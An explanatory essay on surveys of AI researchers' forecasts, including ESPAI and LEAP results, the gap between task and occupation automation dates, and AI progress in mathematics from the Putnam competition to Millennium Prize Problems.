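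Most of the 11 tasks whose dates slipped were among those expected soonest. Judging from the same chart, they include poker, Angry Birds, the history essay, sorting lists, StarCraft, both Atari tasks, laundry and LEGO. The survey's method makes some slippage likely for such tasks, because every fitted curve starts at zero on the day of the survey. A task therefore always gets a 50% date in the future, even if some respondents believe a machine has already done it. If the task is repeated in new surveys, its date eventually has to move later.

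Over a longer period, Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with their 2016 dates and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. The three that moved earlier were the last three on the 2016 list. Proving theorems moved about 15 years earlier, and the Putnam competition and writing a bestseller moved by more. Overall, the forecast dates were closer together than in 2016.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

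OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, almost four months after the 2022 survey closed, and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Grace and colleagues mention ChatGPT as part of an eventful year that also brought two widely signed open letters on AI safety and the first steps towards regulation. It is unclear how much of the shift these events caused, because the survey did not ask people why they held their views, and few of them would have answered both rounds.

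The two products plausibly explain some of the changes. Of the 32 repeated tasks, seven had changes with a p-value below 0.05, and all seven were expected sooner than before. People immediately used ChatGPT, or tried to, for three of them: writing fiction, answering open-ended factual questions, and answering questions that have no settled answer. The other four are transcribing speech, translating speech from subtitled films, producing video from a new angle, and winning a 5 km race on two legs. A text chatbot does not directly bear on these four. The paper does not correct for the number of tests, so one or two of the seven changes would be expected by chance, but it would be odd if chance had produced exactly the four that the products do not explain.

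Writing a history essay was perhaps the best-known use of ChatGPT in its first months, yet the expected wait for that task shortened by only 1.2 years, and the predicted date did not move earlier. Respondents already expected it soon in 2022, so the forecast had little room to move. A large shift therefore required a task that was within reach of language models but that respondents in 2022 still expected to be some way off, and writing a bestseller fits both conditions almost perfectly.

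If the new chatbots had convinced researchers that machine reasoning in general was more advanced than they had thought, the predicted date for machines proving theorems should have moved earlier too, but it did not. At most, the respondents seem to have concluded that machines would soon write well, without changing their view of original mathematics.

The forecast for HLMI moved far more than the tasks did, from 2060 to 2047. Even the later of the two question framings in 2023 gave a shorter wait (34 years) than both framings combined had in 2022 (37 years), so framing does not explain the shift. Perhaps ChatGPT impressed researchers by doing many things passably in one system, which bears more on general ability than on any single task. But answers to other general questions hardly changed. The share of respondents who thought progress in their own area had sped up over their careers rose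 only from 56% to 60%, and the median answers on whether HLMI would set off an explosion of further progress were the same in both years.

The addition of more venues in 2023 explains very little of the difference between the two surveys. The 50% dates from authors at the two original conferences differed from those of the other respondents by less than a month for theorems, about three months for the virtual world and under five months for the bestseller.

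## Forecasts made from the end of 2024 to 2026

AI Impacts ran the fourth ESPAI in December 2024, fourteen months after the third, and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. They received 2,052 responses and removed 472 from people invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

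The response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023. A lower rate leaves more room for self-selection, and Grace and colleagues' 2023 comparison of respondents with non-respondents can't establish that a different sample a year later is representative. The sample is also smaller than the 2023 round's 2,778 respondents, although AI Impacts describes the newer round as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. If each person again dated four of 39 tasks, at most about 160 people dated each task, compared with about 250 in 2023.

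### The one late task with a new date

Neither Portfolio's article, which is mainly about the risk of catastrophe, nor the short summary on AI Impacts' website gives dates for individual tasks. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) says the respondents did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. This is the only task date he takes from the report. The same task came last in 2023. The other five late tasks of that year, from the virtual world to publishable theorems, have no sourced date for 2024.

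In 2023, Grace and colleagues put the solution of the open problem at 2050, 27 years ahead. The new date, 2054, is 29 or 30 years ahead of December 2024, so the wait grew by two or three years. Over the same fourteen months, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2047 to 2042. The gap between HLMI and the solution of the open problem therefore grew from three years to twelve.

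A twelve-year gap is harder to dismiss than a three-year one. Researchers may really have come to think that machines could outperform people at every job and still spend a decade failing to solve problems no person has solved.

The new date could also be later just by chance. For theorems, the closest task with a published test, the change between 2022 and 2023 was uncertain by about seven years in either direction, and a four-year move is well within that range. The calculation may also have changed. AI Impacts has reanalysed the 2023 survey since it was first published, and Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey, where Grace and colleagues gave 2060. That one-year difference could be rounding, but a small change of method could move the date for a late and widely disputed task by more. Todd also calls the date a "median estimate", while the earlier rounds used the year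 in which the average probability reached one half.

The safest conclusion is that the forecast date for the open problem did not move earlier. The date for the theorem task also stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Twice in a row, researchers became more optimistic about AI in general but not about the original mathematics for which there are figures.

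### Answers almost two years old

The dates published in September 2026 reflect opinion at the end of 2024, when the survey was taken about 21 months earlier. Opinion had shifted noticeably in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. On 8 September, the same month the dates were published, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, according to the Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*.

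The organisers also caution that researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. People in industry were already less likely than others to respond in 2023, but a better response rate would not add researchers who are never invited because they no longer publish at these venues.

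The survey included no researchers who had seen the laboratories' unreleased work. This probably affected the task dates more than most of the other results, and most likely made them later. The heads of the laboratories predict much faster progress than outside experts do, but they also have products to sell, and their research staff may not share their confidence.

### The LEAP panel on Millennium Prize Problems

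The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions about AI to the same groups of people every few weeks or months. The second wave ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 1,022 members of the public. One question was how likely AI is to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem.

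Murphy and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict general AI.

Such a spread could mean that each expert is unsure, or that each is fairly sure but they disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues find that individual uncertainty and disagreement contribute about equally to the total variation across all of LEAP's questions. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts, though that figure covers the whole panel, not just this question.

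### Why "substantially assist" is a lower bar

The LEAP question and the ESPAI task look similar, and people easily confuse them. Even the 2026 review describes the LEAP forecasts as being about "AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem" and drops the part about assistance. The conditions differ in several ways:

| | ESPAI open problem | LEAP Millennium question |
|---|---|---|
| Which problem | Any one from a list of long-standing open problems | One of the Millennium Prize Problems |
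| Part played by people | No further input once the machine has its task | They may do much of the work, if AI substantially assists |
| Standard of success | A leading laboratory could build such a system within a year | AI has solved the problem or helped to solve it |
| Result of the question | The year in which the average chance reaches 50% | The chance by a given year |

The main difference is how much people contribute. Suppose a mathematician has an idea for solving a problem, uses an AI system to search for a special solution the idea requires, and then proves by hand that the solution has the right properties. If the search was essential, AI has substantially assisted. The machine would still fall far short of the ESPAI condition, because it did not choose the approach, recognise what the search result meant or write the proof. A forecaster can expect this kind of collaboration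 soon and believe that a machine working alone is decades away.

LEAP is stricter in two other ways. It excludes obscure conjectures from lists of open problems, and it requires that somebody has produced the solution, whereas ESPAI requires only that a laboratory could build the system. These conditions should lower the probability, so the 60% gives some indication of how much the experts thought allowing human help raised it.

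A rough calculation shows how low the bar could be. Grigori Perelman set out a proof of one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002, two years after the list appeared, as RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* recalls. Up to the time of the LEAP wave, that makes one solution in about 154 problem-years (seven problems for two and a half years, then six for almost 23). The six remaining problems would add about 92 problem-years by the end of 2040. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, the chance of at least one more by then would be

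1 − e^(−92/154) ≈ 45%

The 45% is the chance of a solution without any acceleration from AI. By 2040 mathematicians may use AI as routinely as they now use computers, so a good part of that 45% could count as solutions with substantial AI assistance, depending on how strictly one reads "substantially". An expert could then give 60% while expecting AI to speed up mathematics only moderately. The estimate is fragile because it rests on a single event and the remaining problems may be harder than the one solved first, but it still makes the median forecast look much less bold than it sounds.

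The ESPAI date can be turned into a probability in a similar way. If the respondents' average curve were a simple exponential with an even chance about 29.5 years after the survey, it would pass 31% at the end of 2040:

1 − 2^(−16/29.5) ≈ 31%

This figure is only a guide, because the true curve may have a different shape. It is about half the median LEAP forecast and close to LEAP's 25th-percentile forecast of 30%. The looser wording probably accounts for much of the difference. LEAP also asked its question eight or nine months later, chose its panel differently, and published a median, whereas ESPAI normally averages everyone's curves. The two sets of numbers are not enough to separate the effects of these differences.

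### What high and low forecasters said

LEAP, unlike ESPAI, asks people to explain their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations across the whole panel.

On the Millennium question, forecasters who gave high probabilities often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as strong and concrete evidence. In January 2025 he said that the company, working with a team of mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. The problem later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Forecasters who gave low probabilities mostly did not mention the remark, or dismissed such statements from companies.

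Both reactions are reasonable. Hassabis knew of work that nobody outside could inspect, and he named a period short enough for others to hold him to it. But he had an interest in making the work sound promising, and mathematicians have often wrongly believed they were close to solving a famous problem. His example fits the LEAP wording far better than the ESPAI wording, because he described a partnership between AI and human mathematicians. Somebody who fully believed him could have answered 90% on the LEAP question and still expected AI to master the ESPAI task only in the 2050s.

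The experts disagreed partly about mathematics and partly about how far to trust what laboratories say about themselves. A survey of academic researchers can't settle the second disagreement, because most of them have no more access to unreleased work than anyone else. The claim of September 2026 was about the problem Hassabis had in mind, but it came from a different company, about 20 months after his remark.

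Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and estimated a 7% chance by December 2027, had a more technical reason for doubt. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, such as those in the FrontierMath benchmark, and having new insights. He also did not expect AI to reach the top of that benchmark so soon.

This was a serious argument. A benchmark question has an answer that somebody has already found, usually with existing methods, and a system can be trained on thousands of similar questions. An open problem may require a concept nobody has yet thought of. In 2025 there was little direct evidence on whether skill at benchmark questions would carry over to open problems, so forecasters had to guess. Todd's 7% is also close to the chance implied by the old rate of solutions. If he made the estimate when he joined the panel, that rate gives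 a chance of about 9%, by the calculation above, of any solution by the end of 2027, with or without AI. He was in effect expecting AI to make almost no difference to these problems for two years, and he now calls his forecast "woefully off".

A few people expected much more. Todd says one of them was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted the recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, a month before the LEAP wave opened. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry's promises, called it "pure fantasy".

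### Other hard tasks on the LEAP panel

The panel has also considered achievements that resemble late ESPAI tasks, usually as part of a broader question. One question described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. According to *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving 49% for the moderate one.

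The 23% seems high beside the ESPAI dates. The 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of writing a bestseller by about 2030 but a publishable machine-learning paper only by 2042, and the rapid scenario requires research far beyond a single paper. A reader of the post who compared the summary with the underlying report disputes the figure, and argues that it may seriously misstate what people answered about the three scenarios. The scenario is also hard to forecast because it combines several achievements. If AI were transforming research by 2030 but still wrote mediocre novels, people could disagree about which scenario had occurred. The 23% is therefore poor evidence about any one of these tasks.

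In the eighth wave, in the spring of 2026, the panel dated a more clearly defined achievement. The research organisation METR measures AI systems on software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. LEAP asked when a system would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the medians:

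| Group | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 |
| Experts | 2030 |
| Public | 2037 |

The superforecasters were the most optimistic here. Their median year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2047, only slightly earlier than the experts'.

The experts' answers imply a sharp slowdown. At the time of the survey, the best systems managed tasks of about one and a half hours at this success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is more than one doubling in about eight months. Reaching 8 hours would take only about one and a quarter more doublings, yet the median expert gave this an even chance only by 2030, at least three years later. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow. People may also readily extend a recent trend for a few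 months but become more cautious when asked about a more distant year. If so, the same habit would have made forecasts for the late ESPAI tasks later than the forecasters' own view of current progress implied.

### Forecasts after September 2026

OpenAI's claim about Navier–Stokes changed what some forecasters were willing to say. Todd wrote in October 2026 that he counted the problem as apparently solved, although formal validation could still take several years. In a column for RTVI that September, Andrei Sobolevsky, director of the Higher School of Modern Mathematics at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, predicted that most of the five remaining problems, and perhaps all of them, would be solved within five to ten years. He added that his forecast would very probably be wrong.

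Sobolevsky did not say AI would have to work alone, so his forecast is closer to the LEAP question than to the ESPAI task. It still differs greatly from the other forecasts. A year earlier, the median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance of one such solution by 2040, while Sobolevsky expected at least three more by 2036. He is one mathematician writing within weeks of a dramatic announcement, and that one problem seems to have been solved is little evidence of how hard the others are.

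The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. Playtech's Romanian report on the results, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, covers their views on general abilities, not concrete tasks. About 22% thought artificial general intelligence already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews set a much lower bar than HLMI, defining artificial general intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks the system was not trained for.

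The answers on recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps build a better version of itself and each new version continues the process with little human intervention, are the closest to a late ESPAI task. About 26% thought this was already possible, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% put it between three and 25 years away. The 2023 ESPAI date for researching and writing a machine-learning paper was 2042. Opinion may have moved a long way in three years, but these two surveys aren't enough to establish that. With 103 respondents, each of these percentages could be off by eight or nine points through chance alone. There was also no written criterion for "improving itself", so one person may have pictured a model that writes some of its own training code and another a laboratory with no people in it. Of the same respondents, 52% also thought that general intelligence would require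 a fundamental breakthrough.

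## Why whole occupations are dated decades after single tasks

In every round, ESPAI's two questions about all human work have produced dates decades apart. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reach 10% and 50% probability. The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

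| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap between 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 | 56 years |

The later date for occupations is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, people have no advantage in any part of a job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. If anything, the FAOL definition is slightly more lenient, since it only requires that suitable machines "could be built".

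AI Impacts asked some participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL), so no one gave both dates and the contradiction is between two groups. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, and chance differences between them are far too small to explain the gap.

The averaging method doesn't explain it either, because the gap is already there in the unprocessed answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the medians for the 2023 round:

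| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The typical person asked about tasks was 90% sure that machines would succeed within 50 years, while the typical person asked about occupations gave full automation of labor a 50% chance within 70 years. Fewer than 1% of those asked about occupations can have answered "never", because that answer was entered as 100,000,000 years and the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years.

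### Four named occupations and the last one

Respondents estimate when four occupations could be automated before they answer the question about full automation of labor (FAOL). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance of automation by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. They put the 50% date for AI researchers at least 80 years away.

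Grace and colleagues plot the 2023 dates without printing the years, but the order of the points narrows them down. For example, the truck driver falls between two tasks that are both 12 years ahead. The last column shows how much the number of years until a 50% chance fell between 2022 and 2023, with the confidence interval, among respondents who named years.

| Occupation | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2023 | Wait shortened by (years) |
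|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | Between 2031 and 2035 | 3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) |
| Truck driver | 2027 | About 2035 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.4) |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | 5.9 (0.3 to 11.6) |
| AI researcher | 2096 or later | After the surgeon, before 2116 | 21.8 (8.6 to 35.1) |

All four dates in the combined forecasts were later in 2022 than in 2023. For 2024, Portfolio reports the two general dates but none for single occupations.

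In 2016, researchers expected truck driving to be automated in 11 years. In 2023, after seven years of progress, they expected it to take about 12 more. Their estimate for the job of AI researcher got shorter, and it changed far more than the estimate for any other occupation on the list.

The forecast dates for automating the work of truck drivers and retail salespeople fall before HLMI, but those for surgeons and AI researchers fall after it. The puzzle appears even with one occupation. If machines can do every task by 2047, they can do everything a surgeon does by then, yet the forecast date for surgeons is at least six years later.

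AI Impacts then asks respondents to name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and to date it. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers using the categories of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. These were the five most common:

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
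| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Many respondents evidently named work close to their own. They know its difficulties better than outsiders do, but they may also find it hard to imagine a machine replacing them. AI Impacts had also just prompted them with "AI researcher". No building or repair trade is in the top five, although wiring a house had one of the latest predicted dates on the 2023 task list.

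### Testing the explanations

The order of the questions could well push FAOL later. People who date FAOL have just considered four occupations and then picked the hardest occupation they could think of, while people who date HLMI have no such example in mind. But question order can't be the whole cause, because respondents dated the surgeon and the AI researcher before they had to think of a last occupation, and these dates were already later than HLMI. In 2016 the date for the AI researcher was at least 35 years after the date for HLMI, which is nearly half of that year's gap between HLMI and FAOL.

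The FAOL question also lacks the HLMI question's assumption that science continues undisrupted, so those who answered it may have allowed for wars or other catastrophes. A rough calculation shows how much they would have had to allow for. Suppose the two groups agreed about the technology, and the FAOL group multiplied each probability by 1 − d, where d is the chance that a disruption has blocked automation by then:

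FAOL(t) = (1 − d) × HLMI(t)

When Adamczewski reran the original method, the FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve had passed 50%. That gap requires d to be at least 60%. In 2110 the FAOL curve stood at 50% and the HLMI curve at 80%, which requires a d of about 38%. So researchers would have had to think that a disaster would more likely than not interrupt science by the middle of the century, and that in many cases science would later recover. Some may have made a small allowance for such a disaster, but it is hard to believe that this explains most of the gap.

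A better explanation is that people read "task" as something short and well specified, like the items on the survey's list. One item in the 2023 survey, forecast for 2042, is producing a machine-learning paper when the research question is already given. Respondents put the occupation of AI researcher at least 11 years later, perhaps because a researcher must also decide which questions are worth studying, abandon projects that aren't working and keep a programme going for years. These are also tasks under the HLMI definition, but a respondent thinking of typical examples could easily overlook them.

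This explanation also fits the order of the occupations fairly well. Driving and selling, which come early, consist largely of short, repeated tasks. Science and management, which people often named as the last to be automated, involve long projects with loosely defined goals.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a survey of the US public and staff at the AI company Anthropic. It found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. A discovery needs only one success, while 80% of a job covers many duties. The comparison is loose, because people may believe that their own job is special, but it suggests that AI researchers are not the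 only people who treat feats and jobs differently.

The need for physical presence, customers' trust or somebody who is legally responsible may add years to particular jobs, and could explain the surgeon's late date, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. The survey's definitions should rule out much of its effect, though respondents don't always follow instructions. Truck drivers are physically present and answerable for accidents, and salespeople work face to face with customers, yet those two occupations have the earliest dates. AI research has the latest, although it is mostly done at a computer and involves no patients to reassure.

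Finally, experts may have no settled view about dates so far ahead and form one in response to the question's wording. Their answers do change a lot with differences in wording that shouldn't matter, as with the two framings of the HLMI question. If they have no settled view, it makes little sense to ask which of the two dates they really believe.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extended that rate in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This does little to explain the gap, because areas such as speech recognition are more like tasks than occupations, and the projection would be close to the HLMI date under almost any explanation.

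Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They suggest that it is a framing effect if both questions describe the same event, but say that participants may see tasks and occupations as less connected than the definitions imply. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey also call the cause unclear and say that the different definitions and question formats may contribute. The most likely cause seems to be that participants read "task" narrowly, and that the order of the questions makes this worse. AI Impacts could cheaply test the effect of question order by asking a random group about full automation of labour (FAOL) without mentioning any occupation first.

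### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers, changing one step at a time. He first replaced the mean of everyone's probabilities with the median, partly for convenience. The median curve is the same whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement.

In each case he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it. For early years, most respondents give a low probability and a few give a high one, which raises the mean but not the median. For distant years, a few doubters lower the mean. The median curve is therefore steeper and makes the group look more certain. Using the median barely changes the 50% years for HLMI and FAOL, though, so the gap between them remains.

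Adamczewski found that many respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, while many others put it near one. Answers about HLMI showed no such split in any year. The FAOL date of 2116 is thus roughly the year in which the confident group comes to outweigh the sceptical one, and few respondents may hold a view close to it. A slightly different mix of respondents could move the date by years. In 2023, respondents who had published at the survey's two original conferences differed from the others by more than six years on FAOL, but by only three months on HLMI.

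Adamczewski's second change was to the curves fitted to each person's three answers. He judged the gamma curve's fit extremely poor for more than 15% of respondents. One of them had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. He replaced the gamma with flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three points, and also tried other standard families such as the Weibull distribution, but the combined forecast hardly changed.

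Every choice of curve still requires extrapolation, however. People who answered about FAOL in the fixed-years form gave no probability for any date more than 50 years ahead, and their average at 50 years was only 25%. The combined 50% date is 93 years ahead.

Combining the two questions has a much larger effect. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. In the table, the separate curves use the original method, and the combined one uses the median and his flexible curves. (His rerun puts FAOL at 2110, six years earlier than the published date.)

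| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast reaches 80% before either of the separate ones because its median curve is steeper. This doesn't indicate that respondents agreed, since the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

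His reason for pooling is that readers remember one number and usually choose the earlier one. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. This is a small sample, and the organisers had encouraged people to report that date alone. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gave only an HLMI date in its summary, because nobody had yet analysed the FAOL answers, and warned that the figure was probably low for that reason.

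Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling. Pooling is reasonable if the two questions describe the same event, and AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers in a similar way. But if respondents distinguish between doing tasks and doing jobs, the pooled date of 2073 averages answers to two different questions and hides the difference between them. Quoting each question's date separately is safer.

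### When people stop doing the work

A late date on the task list is only a forecast of when machines could do that task. It may take much longer before they could do the whole occupation, as the dates for the machine-learning paper and the AI researcher suggest. Even FAOL requires only that the machines could exist. Employers would still have to buy them, and customers and regulators would have to accept them. Thousands of people could still be writing machine-learning papers in 2050 even if the 2042 forecast is right.

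Economists expect gains in AI capability to have only a weak effect on employment, at least at first. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. In its fastest scenario for 2030, AI does years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive, which is well beyond most of the ESPAI tasks. Even in that scenario, the economists expected 59.3% of working-age Americans to be in the labour force, down from about 61.9% at the time of the survey.

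Economists may be too cautious. Chivers (2026) points out in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that they have mostly been sceptical that AI affects employment, and some have only recently begun to take large disruption seriously. Their forecast also stops in 2030, which leaves businesses very little time to reorganise around machines that would only just have arrived.

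## Mathematics from competition problems to Millennium Prize Problems

Three of the tasks that researchers expected machines to master late are mathematical: matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, proving theorems fit for top journals, and solving a famous open problem. The 2023 respondents expected machines to match the Putnam entrants in less than ten years, prove the theorems in 2045 and solve the open problem in 2050. By December 2026, machines could very probably do the Putnam task and, on a reasonable reading of its success condition, the open-problem task. The theorem task is harder to judge, mainly because the machine must also decide what to prove.

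### The Putnam competition

The Putnam math competition gives undergraduates six hours for twelve problems, most of which require a written proof. In 2016, researchers thought machines would need about 34 years to match the best entrants.

By November 2025, language models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students, according to Yang-Hui He (2025) in *Mathematics*. A gold medal alone would not meet the survey's condition, which is to match the best Putnam contestants. About one Olympiad contestant in twelve wins gold, and the Olympiad does not require the university algebra and analysis that the Putnam does.

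Neither gap is large, and AI systems have since solved much harder problems. In a controlled test in 2026, publicly available systems solved research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, for at most a few hundred dollars each. Such systems are unlikely to fail on problems meant to take undergraduates half an hour, so the task is almost certainly feasible in the survey's sense.

### Training on answers that a program can check

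A language model begins as a program that predicts text. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, explains the method to an audience of mathematicians. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with adjustable numbers θ gives each token t_i a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and training lowers the quantity

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(t_i | t_1 … t_(i−1))

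averaged over a huge sample of writing. The model learns to continue a page of mathematics as the people who write such pages would, mistakes included.

Laboratories then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning. Williamson credits this second stage with turning a text predictor into something that produces "mathematics that is sometimes correct", and notes that the leading laboratories keep the details secret. The basic idea is simple, though. The model writes many solutions to a problem with a known answer. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the solution y a reward r(y), which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then moves θ in the direction that raises the average reward:

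∇J(θ) = E[r(y) ∇ log p_θ(y)]

This is almost the same calculation as before, except that the model learns from its own correct solutions. Practical methods also make the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write out the solutions, so the amount of training material depends on how many problems have checkable answers and how much computing the laboratory can afford.

A right answer can come from faulty reasoning, and most research questions call for a proof rather than a number. Formal proof helps with both problems. In a language such as Lean, each step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies standard definitions and theorems.

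Such checks matter more as proofs get longer. If a machine gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing catches its errors, it will write a correct 1,000-step proof about once in 23,000 attempts, because 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043. If a program rejects each bad step immediately, the machine can retry that step.

Checking also makes it worthwhile to attempt the same problem thousands of times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

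1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof. The true figure would be lower, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way. Even if the attempts were independent, they would be of little use without a checker, because somebody would have to read 5,000 proofs to find the about five that work.

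Yang-Hui He compared mathematics with Go, suggesting in 2025 that reinforcement learning might find proofs of major open problems once software could accurately translate ordinary proofs into Lean. One obstacle was that people had written only millions of lines of Lean, while language models typically need billions to learn from.

In the 2016 forecasts, machines would master mathematics around the time they could write bestselling novels, long after poker and StarCraft. For training, mathematics turned out to be more like the games, because a program can check whether a proof is correct much as it can check who won, but has no comparable test for whether a novel is good.

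### Theorems fit for top journals

To satisfy the survey's condition, a machine must routinely and autonomously prove theorems that meet the standard of top journals, and it must think of the theorems itself.

Much of the public evidence about AI and research mathematics is poor. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, complains that people announce successes but not failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used and how much a human helped. He singles out one project as an exception.

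First Proof is an independent test that uses batches of ten research problems from working mathematicians in many fields. Each contributor has a solution but has never posted it online, so a system cannot have learned it in training or look it up. In the second batch, the organisers tested four AI systems under controlled conditions, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and clarity. To pass, a solution had to be essentially flawless or need only minor revisions, which is roughly the standard for acceptance by a journal. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system.

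The result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than a 70% success rate would usually be. The four systems solved seven problems between them, so any one of them may have solved fewer. With only ten problems, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, even if they were a random selection of similar problems. The contributors had also solved all ten, so each was known to have a proof within human reach, which a mathematician starting on a new question can't assume.

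FrontierMath, a set of a few hundred questions from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers a similar range of difficulty. Its four tiers run from undergraduate mathematics to questions whose solution would be publishable. In May 2025, Epoch invited about thirty mathematicians, including Yang-Hui He, to help test it, and the models answered between 10% and 30% correctly. He reports a consensus that using the models often felt like "talking to an experienced colleague". AI has since reached the top of the benchmark, as Todd noted, but these questions also have known answers.

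Results on open questions are more mixed. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems of very uneven difficulty, which a public website tracks. Tao writes that the site already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has offered to check and vouch for them, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to judge. A journal cannot publish such a proof until someone does this work, so machines could produce publishable proofs faster than people can check them.

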